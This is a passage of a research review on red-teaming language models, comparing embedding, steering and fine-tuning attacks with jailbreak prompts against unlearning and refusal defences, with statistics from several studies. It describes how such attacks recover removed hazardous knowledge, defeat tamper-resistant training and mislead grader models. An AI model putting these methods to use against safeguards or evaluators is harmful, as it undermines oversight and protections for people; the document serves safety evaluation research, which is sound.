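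Testers can easily avoid some of this shortfall. They can start the embedding search from each known jailbreak prompt and keep the best result, so that the internal attack never scores below those prompts. *Prefix-Tuning* found that starting from the activations of real words worked much better than a random start when there was little training data. Testers can also check answers throughout the search. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, success was 68.5 percent when they counted only the answer given when the target phrase first appeared, and 100 percent when they counted every answer during the search. Finally, testers can run the search for longer to see whether the score is still rising. When Akar doubled the number of steps in a text search for jailbreaks, success on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 9 of 22 requests to 12.

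None of these checks shows that the remaining shortfall is small. They can only reveal that it is large.

### When the bound is too high to be useful

The best possible embedding-space attack may succeed against every model, even a safe one. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for almost any setting of the weights, a standard transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) can produce any output if given the right sequence of input vectors.

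The core of the proof is short. A typical block in a transformer takes an input x, rescales it to a standard size, applies some function f to the result, and adds this to the original x. Because of the rescaling, the part it adds can never be larger than some fixed amount M. To get a chosen output y, an attacker needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(rescaled x).

The right-hand side is always within a distance M of y, so it sends every point in a ball of radius M around y to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the input the attacker needs. Repeating this argument from the last block to the first covers the whole stack. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

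GPT-2 obviously hadn't learned the sentence in training; the attackers had encoded it in the vectors. If an unrestricted attack can do this, its success is not evidence that the model learned the information, and a bound of 100 percent for every model is correct but useless.

The result doesn't fully apply to chat models. It covers the case where someone reads an output at every input position at once, but a chat model writes one token at a time and feeds each one back in. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly cover prompt attacks that exploit this process. They also prove only that the input vectors exist, and finding them might take an impractical amount of computation.

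Still, on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio, the attack itself could supply the answer. Picking one of four options takes only two bits of information, and twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, hold about 1.3 million bits. Che and colleagues guarded against this by using one attack for all prompts, but restricting the attack in this way can break the containment argument. Testers therefore have to give up some of the guarantee to get a meaningful score.

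### Where containment fails

An internal attack bounds what prompts can achieve only if it could reproduce the effect of any prompt. Most of the internal attacks that testers use can't do this.

Some attacks can move each embedding only a short distance from where it started. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses such attacks to train models, because searching for the worst string of tokens at every training step would take too much computation. If the permitted distance is too small to turn one token into another, the only prompt within range is the original request. The attacker can't reword it, translate it or add a story around it.

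Such attacks can still be powerful. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), changes to the embeddings jailbroke the models even though they were so small that converting each vector back to its nearest token returned the original request word for word. High success rates like these may well exceed what prompts achieve, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved a bound for small changes and explained why it stops there. Let R be the share of inputs for which no change within some set distance alters the model's decision, and let V be the share of attacks that produce a bad output. If the model gives no bad outputs on unaltered inputs, and every attack stays within that distance, then

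V ≤ 1 − R.

The bound holds because an attack that turns an acceptable output into a bad one has changed the decision somewhere within the permitted distance, so the attacked input doesn't count towards R. If 92 percent of inputs are stable, at most 8 percent of these attacks can succeed. If the model also gives bad outputs on 3 percent of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 11 percent.

Jailbreaks usually make much larger changes. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats a harmful request and its jailbreak version as two points in the same embedding space, and a successful jailbreak as one far enough from the original request to turn a refusal into an answer. The proof doesn't cover attacks beyond the set distance. For those, Maloyan fits a curve to the results of known attacks and describes it as an empirical pattern that may differ between families of models. Even within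 the set distance, testers have to find the worst change to calculate R. If they miss it, they will overestimate the model's stability, so a form of the search shortfall remains.

A steering vector pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the request, whereas a prompt can affect different positions in different ways, and an attacker can write a new one for each request. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that the chance of a steered request producing exactly the same activations as a prompt is zero, both for random steering vectors and for those calculated in the same way as the refusal direction. This is because there are only finitely many prompts below a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space.

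People mostly cite this result as a reason not to read too much into steering attacks, but it also undermines the guarantee that steering bounds what prompts can achieve. If steering never reproduces the activations of a jailbreak prompt, then the steering attacker's options don't include the prompt writer's. The theorem concerns exact matches, so it leaves open whether steering and prompts produce similar activations or equally harmful answers. Akar found one case in which text did slightly better. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the "answer in German" vector directly worked on 27 of 30 questions. A single text suffix, which another language model had rewritten into fluent prose halfway through the search, worked on 29 of 30. The difference is small, but steering could not have done worse if its options included every prompt.

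When testers build one embedding attack to cover all requests, they can underestimate an attacker who chooses a different prompt for each request. Suppose that prompt A succeeds 90 percent of the time on one request and 10 percent on another, and that prompt B does the reverse. An attacker who picks the better prompt for each request succeeds 90 percent of the time, but either prompt used alone averages 50 percent. In general, choosing the best prompt for each request does at least as well on average as using the best shared prompt. A shared embedding attack is guaranteed only to match the best shared prompt, so it could average 70 percent and still fall 20 points below this attacker's success rate.

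Twenty vectors can stand in for any 20-token prompt, but many jailbreaks run to hundreds of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 500-token prompt carries at most about 8,300 bits, while 20 vectors have room for over a million, so the vectors may still be the stronger attack in practice. But the model processes 500 positions differently from 20, and no setting of the 20 vectors is guaranteed to have the same effect as the longer prompt. To guarantee that the attack can do whatever a prompt can, testers need at least as many vectors as there are tokens in the longest prompt they are worried about.

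Testers usually ask a fine-tuned model plain questions, and its score may be higher or lower than what the best prompt could get from the original model. Some setting of the weights would surely do at least as well as any prompt, but a short fine-tuning run tries very few settings. If testers could use any setting, they could train the dangerous information into the model, and the bound would be useless again.

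The case for fine-tuning therefore has to rest on results, which have mostly supported it so far. In Che and colleagues' main comparison, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat every prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. But they also report that on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75 percent on WMDP-Bio, while the best internal attack of any kind reached 71 percent.

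### Translating the engineering terms

Testers can't prove a bound for most internal attacks, so they might hope to predict real attackers' success the way engineers predict how long a product will last. Most of the engineering terms have a rough counterpart in model testing.

| Engineering | Testing a language model |
|---|---|
| A unit on test | One harmful request put to the model |
| Stress | The size of a perturbation, the strength of steering or the number of fine-tuning steps |
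| Use conditions | The access, skill and budget of real attackers |
| Failure | An answer that the judge counts as harmful |
| Life | The number of attempts before the first success |
| Acceleration factor | Attempts needed in use, divided by attempts needed in the test |
| Failure mode | The particular way in which the safeguard gives way |

One row of the comparison with chip testing fits badly. Engineers can extrapolate from a chip in an oven at 125 °C to a chip in service at 55 °C because both temperatures are on the same scale. Steering strength is also a scale, but attacks made by writing prompts have no position on it. If testers measure success at several strengths and extrapolate to zero, they will predict what happens when someone makes a harmful request without any attack, but they won't learn what a skilled jailbreaker can do.

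Testers can calculate an acceleration factor if they know the success rates of the internal attack and of a real attacker's prompt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose the internal attack succeeds with probability 0.5 and the attacker's prompt with probability 0.001. The tester needs two attempts on average and the attacker needs 1,000, so the factor is 500.

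This factor applies to averages, whereas the engineers' standard model also needs it to hold for the chance of failure by any given time. The tester has a 50 percent chance of success after one attempt. The attacker doesn't reach 50 percent until about 693 attempts, since 0.999^693 is roughly 0.5. To relate the chances of success, the factor has to be

AF = ln(1 − p_test) / ln(1 − p_use),

which gives 693 in this example. The two versions nearly agree when both probabilities are small. If the test probability were 0.01, the simple ratio would be 10 and the logarithmic formula would also give about 10.

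The bigger problem is that the factor can differ from one request to the next. For heat, the Arrhenius formula can give engineers a reason to expect the same factor for weak and strong chips. No similar law connects steering to prompts. Suppose the internal attack succeeds half the time on two requests, while prompts succeed once in 1,000 attempts on the first and once in 20 on the second. The factors are 500 and 10. A tester who applied the first request's factor to the second would expect attackers to need 1,000 attempts on average, when they would need only 20.

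In Akar's thesis, text reproduced nearly all of an internal attack's effect for one behaviour and only about half for another. On Gemma-2-2B, the German steering vector worked on 90 percent of questions, and text suffixes imitating it worked on 87 percent. When the aim was to stop the same model refusing harmful requests, the steering vector worked on 50 percent and the text on 27 percent. These are percentages of requests, not of repeated attempts, so they aren't acceleration factors.

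Real attackers also adapt, unlike the heat and voltage used to stress-test chips. They look for a model's weakest points, try something else when an attempt fails, and share what works, so their chance of success changes as they go. Someone might make 1,000 attempts before finding a prompt that works half the time. If they post it online, the next person needs two attempts on average. The acceleration factor then falls from 500 to 1, although neither the model nor the internal test has changed.

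Automated attacks can adapt as well. Maloyan built one that repeatedly mutates and rephrases its text to mislead models that grade other models' answers. It worked up to 73.8 percent of the time without access to the model's internals, and up to 62.6 percent of the attacks that succeeded on one open model also worked on another. A success rate measured on a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to how often an attacker like this would succeed.

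### Passing and failing mean different things

An internal attack is therefore more useful as a one-sided test than for predicting a number. If the internal attacker could have reproduced the effect of any prompt, and an excellent search finds nothing harmful, then probably no harmful prompt exists. If the search finds harmful behavior, a prompt may or may not be able to produce it.

Several of these attacks have no obvious counterpart in text. When Akar replaced the free vectors that had made models answer in German with their nearest tokens, the resulting text produced no German. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single embedding that keeps a model reasoning until it hits its length limit. This attack also failed after conversion to real tokens, because even the nearest tokens were too far from the embedding. These failures rule out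 only one crude way of turning vectors into text, and a direct search for text might do better. An earlier paper, *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018), found continuous inputs that made dialogue models produce offensive sentences. This result motivated a search for real text that would do the same.

Mishra and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple text attack that controls how the model's answer begins. Against the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the text attack succeeded 92.8 percent of the time and steering 99.0 percent. Against a version trained to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91.0 percent of the time. The steering results alone would have made the two models look almost equally unsafe. The study scored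 success by searching for stock phrases, which tends to overstate it, so the text attack's zero is probably reliable. But that result covers only one text attack, and Casper's hardened models had also looked good until people tried multi-turn conversations.

How much a tester should learn from each result depends on how often safe and unsafe models pass. Suppose that half of all models are vulnerable to some prompt. The test is harsh, so 70 percent of the models that no prompt could defeat still fail it. Of the vulnerable models, 90 percent fail and 10 percent pass because the search missed a working attack. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is vulnerable to prompts from 50 percent to 25 percent, while a failure raises it only to 56 percent.

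How much testers can learn from a pass depends on how good the search is. If the search were so poor that vulnerable models also passed 30 percent of the time, a model that passed would still have a 50 percent chance of being vulnerable, and the testers would have learned nothing from the pass.

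## Comparing internal attacks with prompts across many models

Anyone who has a model's weights can attack it through its internals and through prompts, then compare the results. Doing this for many models shows how often an internal attack gives a conservative estimate in practice, even without a proof that it must. In the most direct test of this kind, Che and colleagues tried 11 attacks on 65 models that had undergone unlearning and on nine others, most of which had some form of refusal training. None of the models had been trained on the prompt attacks, so the researchers treated these as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks.

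### The models and the attacks

Every model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to it, with 1,600 passages of hazardous biology as the material to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the material to keep. They saved each model at eight evenly spaced points during training, which gave 64 checkpoints. For the 65th model, they used a version that the inventors of TAR, one of the eight methods, had released.

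Five of the attacks changed only the text: GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt, BEAST, and a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. AutoPrompt works much like GCG, while BEAST searches for a string without using gradients. The researchers also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods because they never worked.

The other six attacks altered the model. One perturbed the embeddings of the sentence that introduces the test, and another perturbed that sentence's activations at layer 5. A third, pruning, removed the 15 percent of weights that contributed least to the model's calculations. The last three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text ("benign" fine-tuning) and two adversarially on biology papers. One of the adversarial attacks used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the other changed all the model's weights.

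The containment argument doesn't apply to any of these six attacks, because even the embedding and latent ones were limited in size. So any evidence that the attacks are conservative has to come from the scores.

The prompt attacks also had some handicaps. Each had to use the same added text for every question, which especially weakens PAIR because it normally writes a new prompt for each request. For GCG and AutoPrompt, Che and colleagues generally reported the average performance of the strings they found, whereas a real attacker would use the best one.

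### What the attacks recovered

To choose one checkpoint per method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − 0.25).

The 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on MT-Bench, which grades long answers in conversation. For representation rerouting (RR), accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability fell by about 0.01, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR reduced accuracy almost as much, but general ability fell by 0.38, so its score is only 0.09.

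The table shows the best-scoring checkpoint for each method. The middle columns show the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly, and the last column shows the MT-Bench grade out of 10.

| Method | What it does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
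| RMU | Scrambles activations on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | Adds latent-space attacks to RMU's training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | Trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RR | Turns activations on hazardous text in unrelated directions | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
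| TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the activations that hazardous text relies on | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

In all eight unlearned models, the best internal attack did better than the best prompt, by 7 to 40 percentage points. The gap was widest for GradDiff, followed by RR at 38 points.

Most of this recovery must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights, not from teaching the model the answers again. One fine-tuning run used a single update on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, yet it raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

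TAR is the only method that held up well against fine-tuning, but its model scored 1.2 for conversation, so it was probably too damaged to show much knowledge of anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where fine-tuning restored 27 points of accuracy after RMU but little in models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Collapse doesn't always prevent recovery, though. GradDiff left its model about as incoherent as TAR did, but an internal attack still brought the model's accuracy back to 67 percent.

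In the first row of the table, which shows the original model, a prompt did better than every internal attack. If both scores come from about 1,200 questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.8 points, so a gap of four points is probably not just luck. The most likely explanation is that the original model had no unlearning for fine-tuning to undo, while a good prompt could still get it to use its knowledge a little better. The original model isn't one of the 65, so it doesn't count against the headline result. But a developer who has done no unlearning could underestimate what their model knows by treating its score after fine-tuning as a ceiling.

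### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues measured the compute each attack used by counting passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model on some text, and a backward pass calculates how to change the text, activations or weights to get closer to the target.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
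| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (each kind) | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Fine-tuning appears to take hundreds of times less computation than GCG, but the comparison is rough because a pass over 64 long passages takes far more computation than a pass over one question. The fine-tuning figures also seem too low. The paper says all the runs took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. Even 50 steps would take little computation. The handwritten prompt took somebody's time but no computation, and many real jailbreaks are also written by hand.

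### Exceeding is different from correlating

An internal attack can be informative if it does better than prompts on every model, or if it does well on the models where prompts do well. Suppose testers attack four models and record how many percentage points each attack adds to the score.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Internal attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
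| Internal attack B | 40 | 38 | 41 | 39 |

Attack A always scores lower than the best prompt, but the two correlate perfectly across models. Attack A therefore ranks the models correctly, and a tester who knew that the best prompt does 2.5 times as well could predict the best prompt's score on each model. Attack B always scores higher than the best prompt, so it gives a safe upper estimate for every model. But its correlation with the best prompt is zero, and a tester couldn't use it to learn that Model 4 is four times as exposed as Model 1.

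In Che and colleagues' experiments, the embedding, latent, pruning and benign fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed on the same models as prompts. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks were the ones that outperformed prompts, and the better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The paper's introduction describes this as a way to "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness", but "robustness" must be a mistake for "vulnerability", since a conservative estimate would not overstate robustness.

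The results for the eight best checkpoints look a lot like attack B. Without TAR, the correlation between the best prompt score and the best internal score is almost exactly zero. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a large margin may clearly be of little use as evidence. Prompts scored highest on ELM and RMU+LAT, at 38 and 39 percent. Internal attacks scored 71 percent on ELM and 64 percent on RMU+LAT, but they also scored 67 percent on GradDiff, where prompts hardly worked.

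A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually want an internal attack that outperforms prompts. Someone choosing between two unlearning methods may prefer an attack whose results correlate with those of prompts.

### Attacks that the defenders hadn't seen

GCG, PAIR and the other attacks were already well known, so they may be poor stand-ins for an unforeseen attack. The UK AI Security Institute therefore contributed a proprietary attack. Among the co-authors, only those affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, compared with 64 for the well-known attacks. The correlations were also weaker, although success with pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the attack's success.

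The drop from 64 to 60 means that the institute's attack beat fine-tuning on at least four models where none of the five public prompt attacks had. Adding this one prompt attack raised the number of exceptions from one to at least five, and nobody knows how many there would be with ten more attacks.

Che and colleagues also checked whether results carry over to a different test, the institute's own evaluation of dual-use biology skills. Models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on it, with a correlation of 0.64. Once the researchers allowed for this, the results of most internal attacks on WMDP-Bio predicted little about the remaining differences between models' scores on the second test. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a stress-test result for one kind of harmful task holds for another.

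The experiment on refusal used nine existing variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored their answers with StrongREJECT. Eight of the models were supposed to refuse harmful requests, and on all eight the better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The ninth was an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything, and a prompt attack did better on it. This resembles the result for the original model in the unlearning experiment, since neither model had a safeguard for fine-tuning to remove.

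The results were different for a stronger prompt attack, Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn method provided by the AI testing company Haize Labs. The success of internal attacks correlated with Cascade's success but did not tend to exceed it. Che and colleagues point out that Cascade is a state-of-the-art attack and had several turns, while theirs had one. That explains the result but doesn't make it less important, because real attackers can have long conversations too. It is the study's clearest case of internal attacks failing to provide a conservative estimate, and it came from the most capable prompt attack in the refusal experiment.

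Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a correlation between internal attacks and the ordinary prompts, but they tested only nine models, too few to establish much about it. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, which is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

### Predicting the worst prompt

Testers never have every possible attack, so they might want to use the ones they have to estimate how well the strongest would work. Che and colleagues simulated this with linear regression. They left out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, used a few attacks to predict the success of the best prompt attack, and compared the predictions with the actual results. They also left out one prompt attack at a time to simulate an attack the tester lacks.

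The best combination of four attacks as predictors scored 0.77 when limited to prompts and 0.83 when internal attacks were allowed. The text reports these scores as r, the correlation, but the matching appendix chart shows R², the share of variation that the predictions account for. That share rises from 59 to 69 percent if the scores are correlations, or from 77 to 83 percent if they are R².

Either way, the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Che and colleagues compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination of any attacks. The second set of combinations includes all of the first, so its best result could not have been worse. It is also much larger, so it is more likely to contain a combination that does well by chance. With one of the six prompt attacks left out, there are five ways to choose four from the rest, and adding six internal attacks raises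 that to 330.

The same problem affects another result. Each of the five best combinations of three attacks contained at least one internal attack. But only 20 of the 220 possible combinations consist entirely of prompts, so five combinations picked at random would all include an internal attack about 62 percent of the time.

The researchers argue that their test may understate how useful internal attacks are. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective prompt attacks, work in similar ways and have a correlation of 0.88, so predicting one from the other is easier than predicting a new kind of attack. Internal attacks should help most with the harder task. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. Adding internal attacks made no consistent difference when predicting the average success of prompts instead of the worst case.

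The study also found that three components explain 89 percent of the variation in attack success. Each component is a weighted combination of the 11 attacks, chosen so that a few components together reproduce the results across all 65 models as closely as possible. If the attacks were unrelated and all varied equally, three components would explain only about 27 percent, so 89 percent seems like strong evidence that the attacks have a lot in common.

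But the attacks probably didn't vary equally. As Che and colleagues describe the procedure, they centred each attack's results but didn't put them all on the same scale, so attacks with large effects count for more. If the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks varied by 15 points from model to model and the other nine by 4 points, three components would explain about 78 percent of the variation even with all 11 attacks unrelated. The first component did separate the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the others. Prompt attacks do resemble one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Internal attacks correlate less, both with prompts and with each other. Success rates can't settle whether prompts and internal attacks share a mechanism.

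### How much 64 out of 65 proves

Suppose that the 65 models were a random sample of the models a tester might meet, and that fine-tuning falls short of the best prompt on a share p of all such models. The chance of seeing at most one exception would be

(1 − p)^65 + 65 × p × (1 − p)^64.

This falls to 5 percent when p is 7.1 percent. A tester could therefore be 95 percent confident that fine-tuning falls short on no more than about 7 percent of models. The institute's attack had five exceptions, so its limit is higher, at 15.5 percent. The more familiar two-sided intervals have upper ends of 8.3 percent for fine-tuning and 17.0 percent for the institute's attack.

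The models aren't independent, though. Eight checkpoints from one training run are a bit like eight photographs of the same person. If fine-tuning beats prompts halfway through the run, it will probably still do so a little later. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If n models come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

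Sixty-four checkpoints in groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, are equivalent to about 14 independent models. Even with no exceptions, the 95 percent upper limit on the exception rate is 19 percent.

In the extreme case, all the checkpoints from one method behave alike, and the study has only eight independent results. If none were an exception, the upper limit on the exception rate, p, would come from solving (1 − p)^8 = 0.05, which gives 31 percent, or 37 percent for the two-sided version. The eight refusal-trained models give the same limits, since fine-tuning matched or beat the five ordinary prompt attacks on all of them. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points aren't independent and say they use p-values only as a rough guide.

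These limits apply only to the one base model in the sample, which has eight billion parameters. Che and colleagues name this as a limitation. The limits also apply only to the prompts that the researchers tried. A developer wants to know how often fine-tuning beats the best prompt that anyone will ever find, and the results for the institute's attack and Cascade suggest that it does so less often than 64 times in 65.

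### Other comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison on other base models. Some have tested more unlearned models or more model families, but they mainly compared internal attacks with each other. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine internal attacks on 21 models, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used 150 unlearned models to test ways of measuring unlearning. *RepSelect* (2026) supports one part of the earlier result. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the additional internal attacks it tried, including fine-tuning on harmless text, was stronger than fine-tuning on text about the forgotten subject.

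The study that comes closest to replicating Che and colleagues' work got partly different results. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to the same base model. They attacked the resulting models with an improved version of GCG, with fine-tuning on the hazardous biology the models were supposed to forget, and with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Methods that resisted GCG also tended to resist fine-tuning on the biology, but the link with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks was weaker. Che and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with benign fine-tuning among the best predictors of whether prompts would succeed.

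Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 steps on the biology and 250 on the unrelated tasks, many more than in the earlier study. They also used only one prompt attack, and 12 methods is a small sample. Until someone finds out which difference matters, testers have little basis for choosing one kind of fine-tuning as a predictor of prompt attacks.

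Fan and colleagues also object to measuring unlearning only with multiple-choice questions, as the earlier study did. In one example, two unlearned models choose the same wrong letter, but when asked to answer in their own words, one repeats a meaningless string and the other writes a garbled sentence. They then used a second model to check whether each free answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent after ELM, 18 percent after RR and zero after TAR. So methods that look about equally good on a multiple-choice test can differ considerably in how much knowledge a user can still get by asking.

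There is broader evidence that fine-tuning attacks are more effective than prompt attacks. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest fine-tuning attacks on commercial models scored at least 0.8 on StrongREJECT, while several strong prompt attacks run for comparison all scored below 0.6. Not every internal method has this advantage. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompts on the harmless tasks of controlling a model's personality, sentiment and language. Steering could match prompts when the goal was broad but fell well behind when it was specific.

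*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) is the widest correlation study, covering 33 open models from six families. The researchers combined six prompt attacks into a simulated attacker that tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any prompt worked. This took about 29 minutes per request on a high-end chip, so they looked for a faster way to predict the result. An embedding-space attack took about five seconds, and its success rate had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the simulated attacker's across the model families.

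They also tried sending each request once with no attack, which took about a second. Most models complied with fewer than 5 percent of these plain requests, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. But they ranked the models in almost the same order as the simulated attacker did. The rank correlation was 0.94, higher than for the embedding-space attack or for the third method, which supplies the first words of the model's answer.

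Ranking models by how often they comply with plain requests works only with enough requests. A model that complies with 1 percent of them has about a 60 percent chance of refusing all 50 in a set, which would make it look the same as a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 5 percent. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack ranked models better than plain requests did when there were fewer than 50 requests, and worse when there were more. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is easier to jailbreak may therefore not need an internal attack.

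## Experiments that vary the strength of the attack

The success rates in these comparisons depend on the strength of the attack. Ten steps of fine-tuning may fail where a hundred would succeed, while ten thousand may ruin the model or teach it things it never knew. An attack that is too weak or too strong can therefore mislead a tester who wants to know what prompts could achieve.

### Attacks that are too weak

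People who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and later testers often attack it more successfully. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences against fine-tuning often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked, even the best defences held for only several hundred steps.

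An early version of TAR, the defence that left Che and colleagues' model barely able to hold a conversation, shows how a short test can mislead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers. In each round, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, as earlier work had done. This training made the error rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the error stayed low at later steps, so a test that stopped early would have made the defence look strong. They got better results by making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps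 across as many as 26 attacks.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR, whose claimed resistance had by then grown to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks, and RepNoise. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated that test with the same model, code, data and settings, but put the training examples in five random orders instead of the original fixed one. At two of the three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, the most successful run scored almost as high for harmfulness as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. Random reordering alone also defeated TAR.

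A single run can miss a weakness of this kind. If a random order breaks the defence 30 percent of the time, one run has a 70 percent chance of missing the weakness, and five runs have about a 17 percent chance of all missing it. Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they used another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changed the fine-tuning settings, or altered the template around the test questions.

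In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues search for a strong version of each attack instead of running one fixed version. They pair 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters with nine attacks, and an automatic search tries 40 combinations of settings for every pair, or 7,560 in all. One kind of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests that already contain a jailbreak trick, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. The embedding-space attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a tester who ran only that attack would have thought them much safer.

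The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one fine-tuning attack to 64 steps, with harmful material in only 2 percent of the examples, and tuned two defences to resist it. With the tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. After the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

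Switching to a different attack can make a test harder than running the same attack for longer. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two attacks requiring little compute and no training raised success rates from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent against defences built to survive fine-tuning.

### What counts as a success

How strong an attack looks can also depend on which answers are counted. Schwinn and colleagues' success rate on Llama 2 rose from 68.5 to 100 percent when they counted every answer produced during the search.

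For attacks shared by many requests, Schwinn and colleagues used another rule and counted only the final set of vectors. In their tests on new requests, those vectors always did worse than some earlier ones, though the rule would be reasonable for an attack that kept improving throughout the search. Some attacks on the Llama models even did better when the researchers built them from a quarter of the requests instead of half, which they attributed to the smaller number of optimisation steps. Giving the attack more vectors didn't always help either, and on a model called Vicuna it lowered the success rate of a shared attack from 87.1 to 71.2 percent. An attack with more steps or more freedom can therefore be weaker in practice because of the search shortfall.

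Counting any harmful answer makes sense for a worst-case estimate if real attackers can recognise a good one. An attacker who asks for malware can run each answer to see whether it works, but one who asks how to modify a pathogen may have no way to tell which of 100 answers is right.

This rule also makes it hard to compare studies that used different numbers of attempts. If each answer independently has a 3 percent chance of being harmful, a tester who samples one answer per request will report a success rate of about 3 percent, and one who samples 100 will report about 95 percent.

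### Attacks that damage the model

A strong enough attack can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing. To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues accept an attack only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B scores 59 percent before an attack, so it must still score at least about 53 percent afterward.

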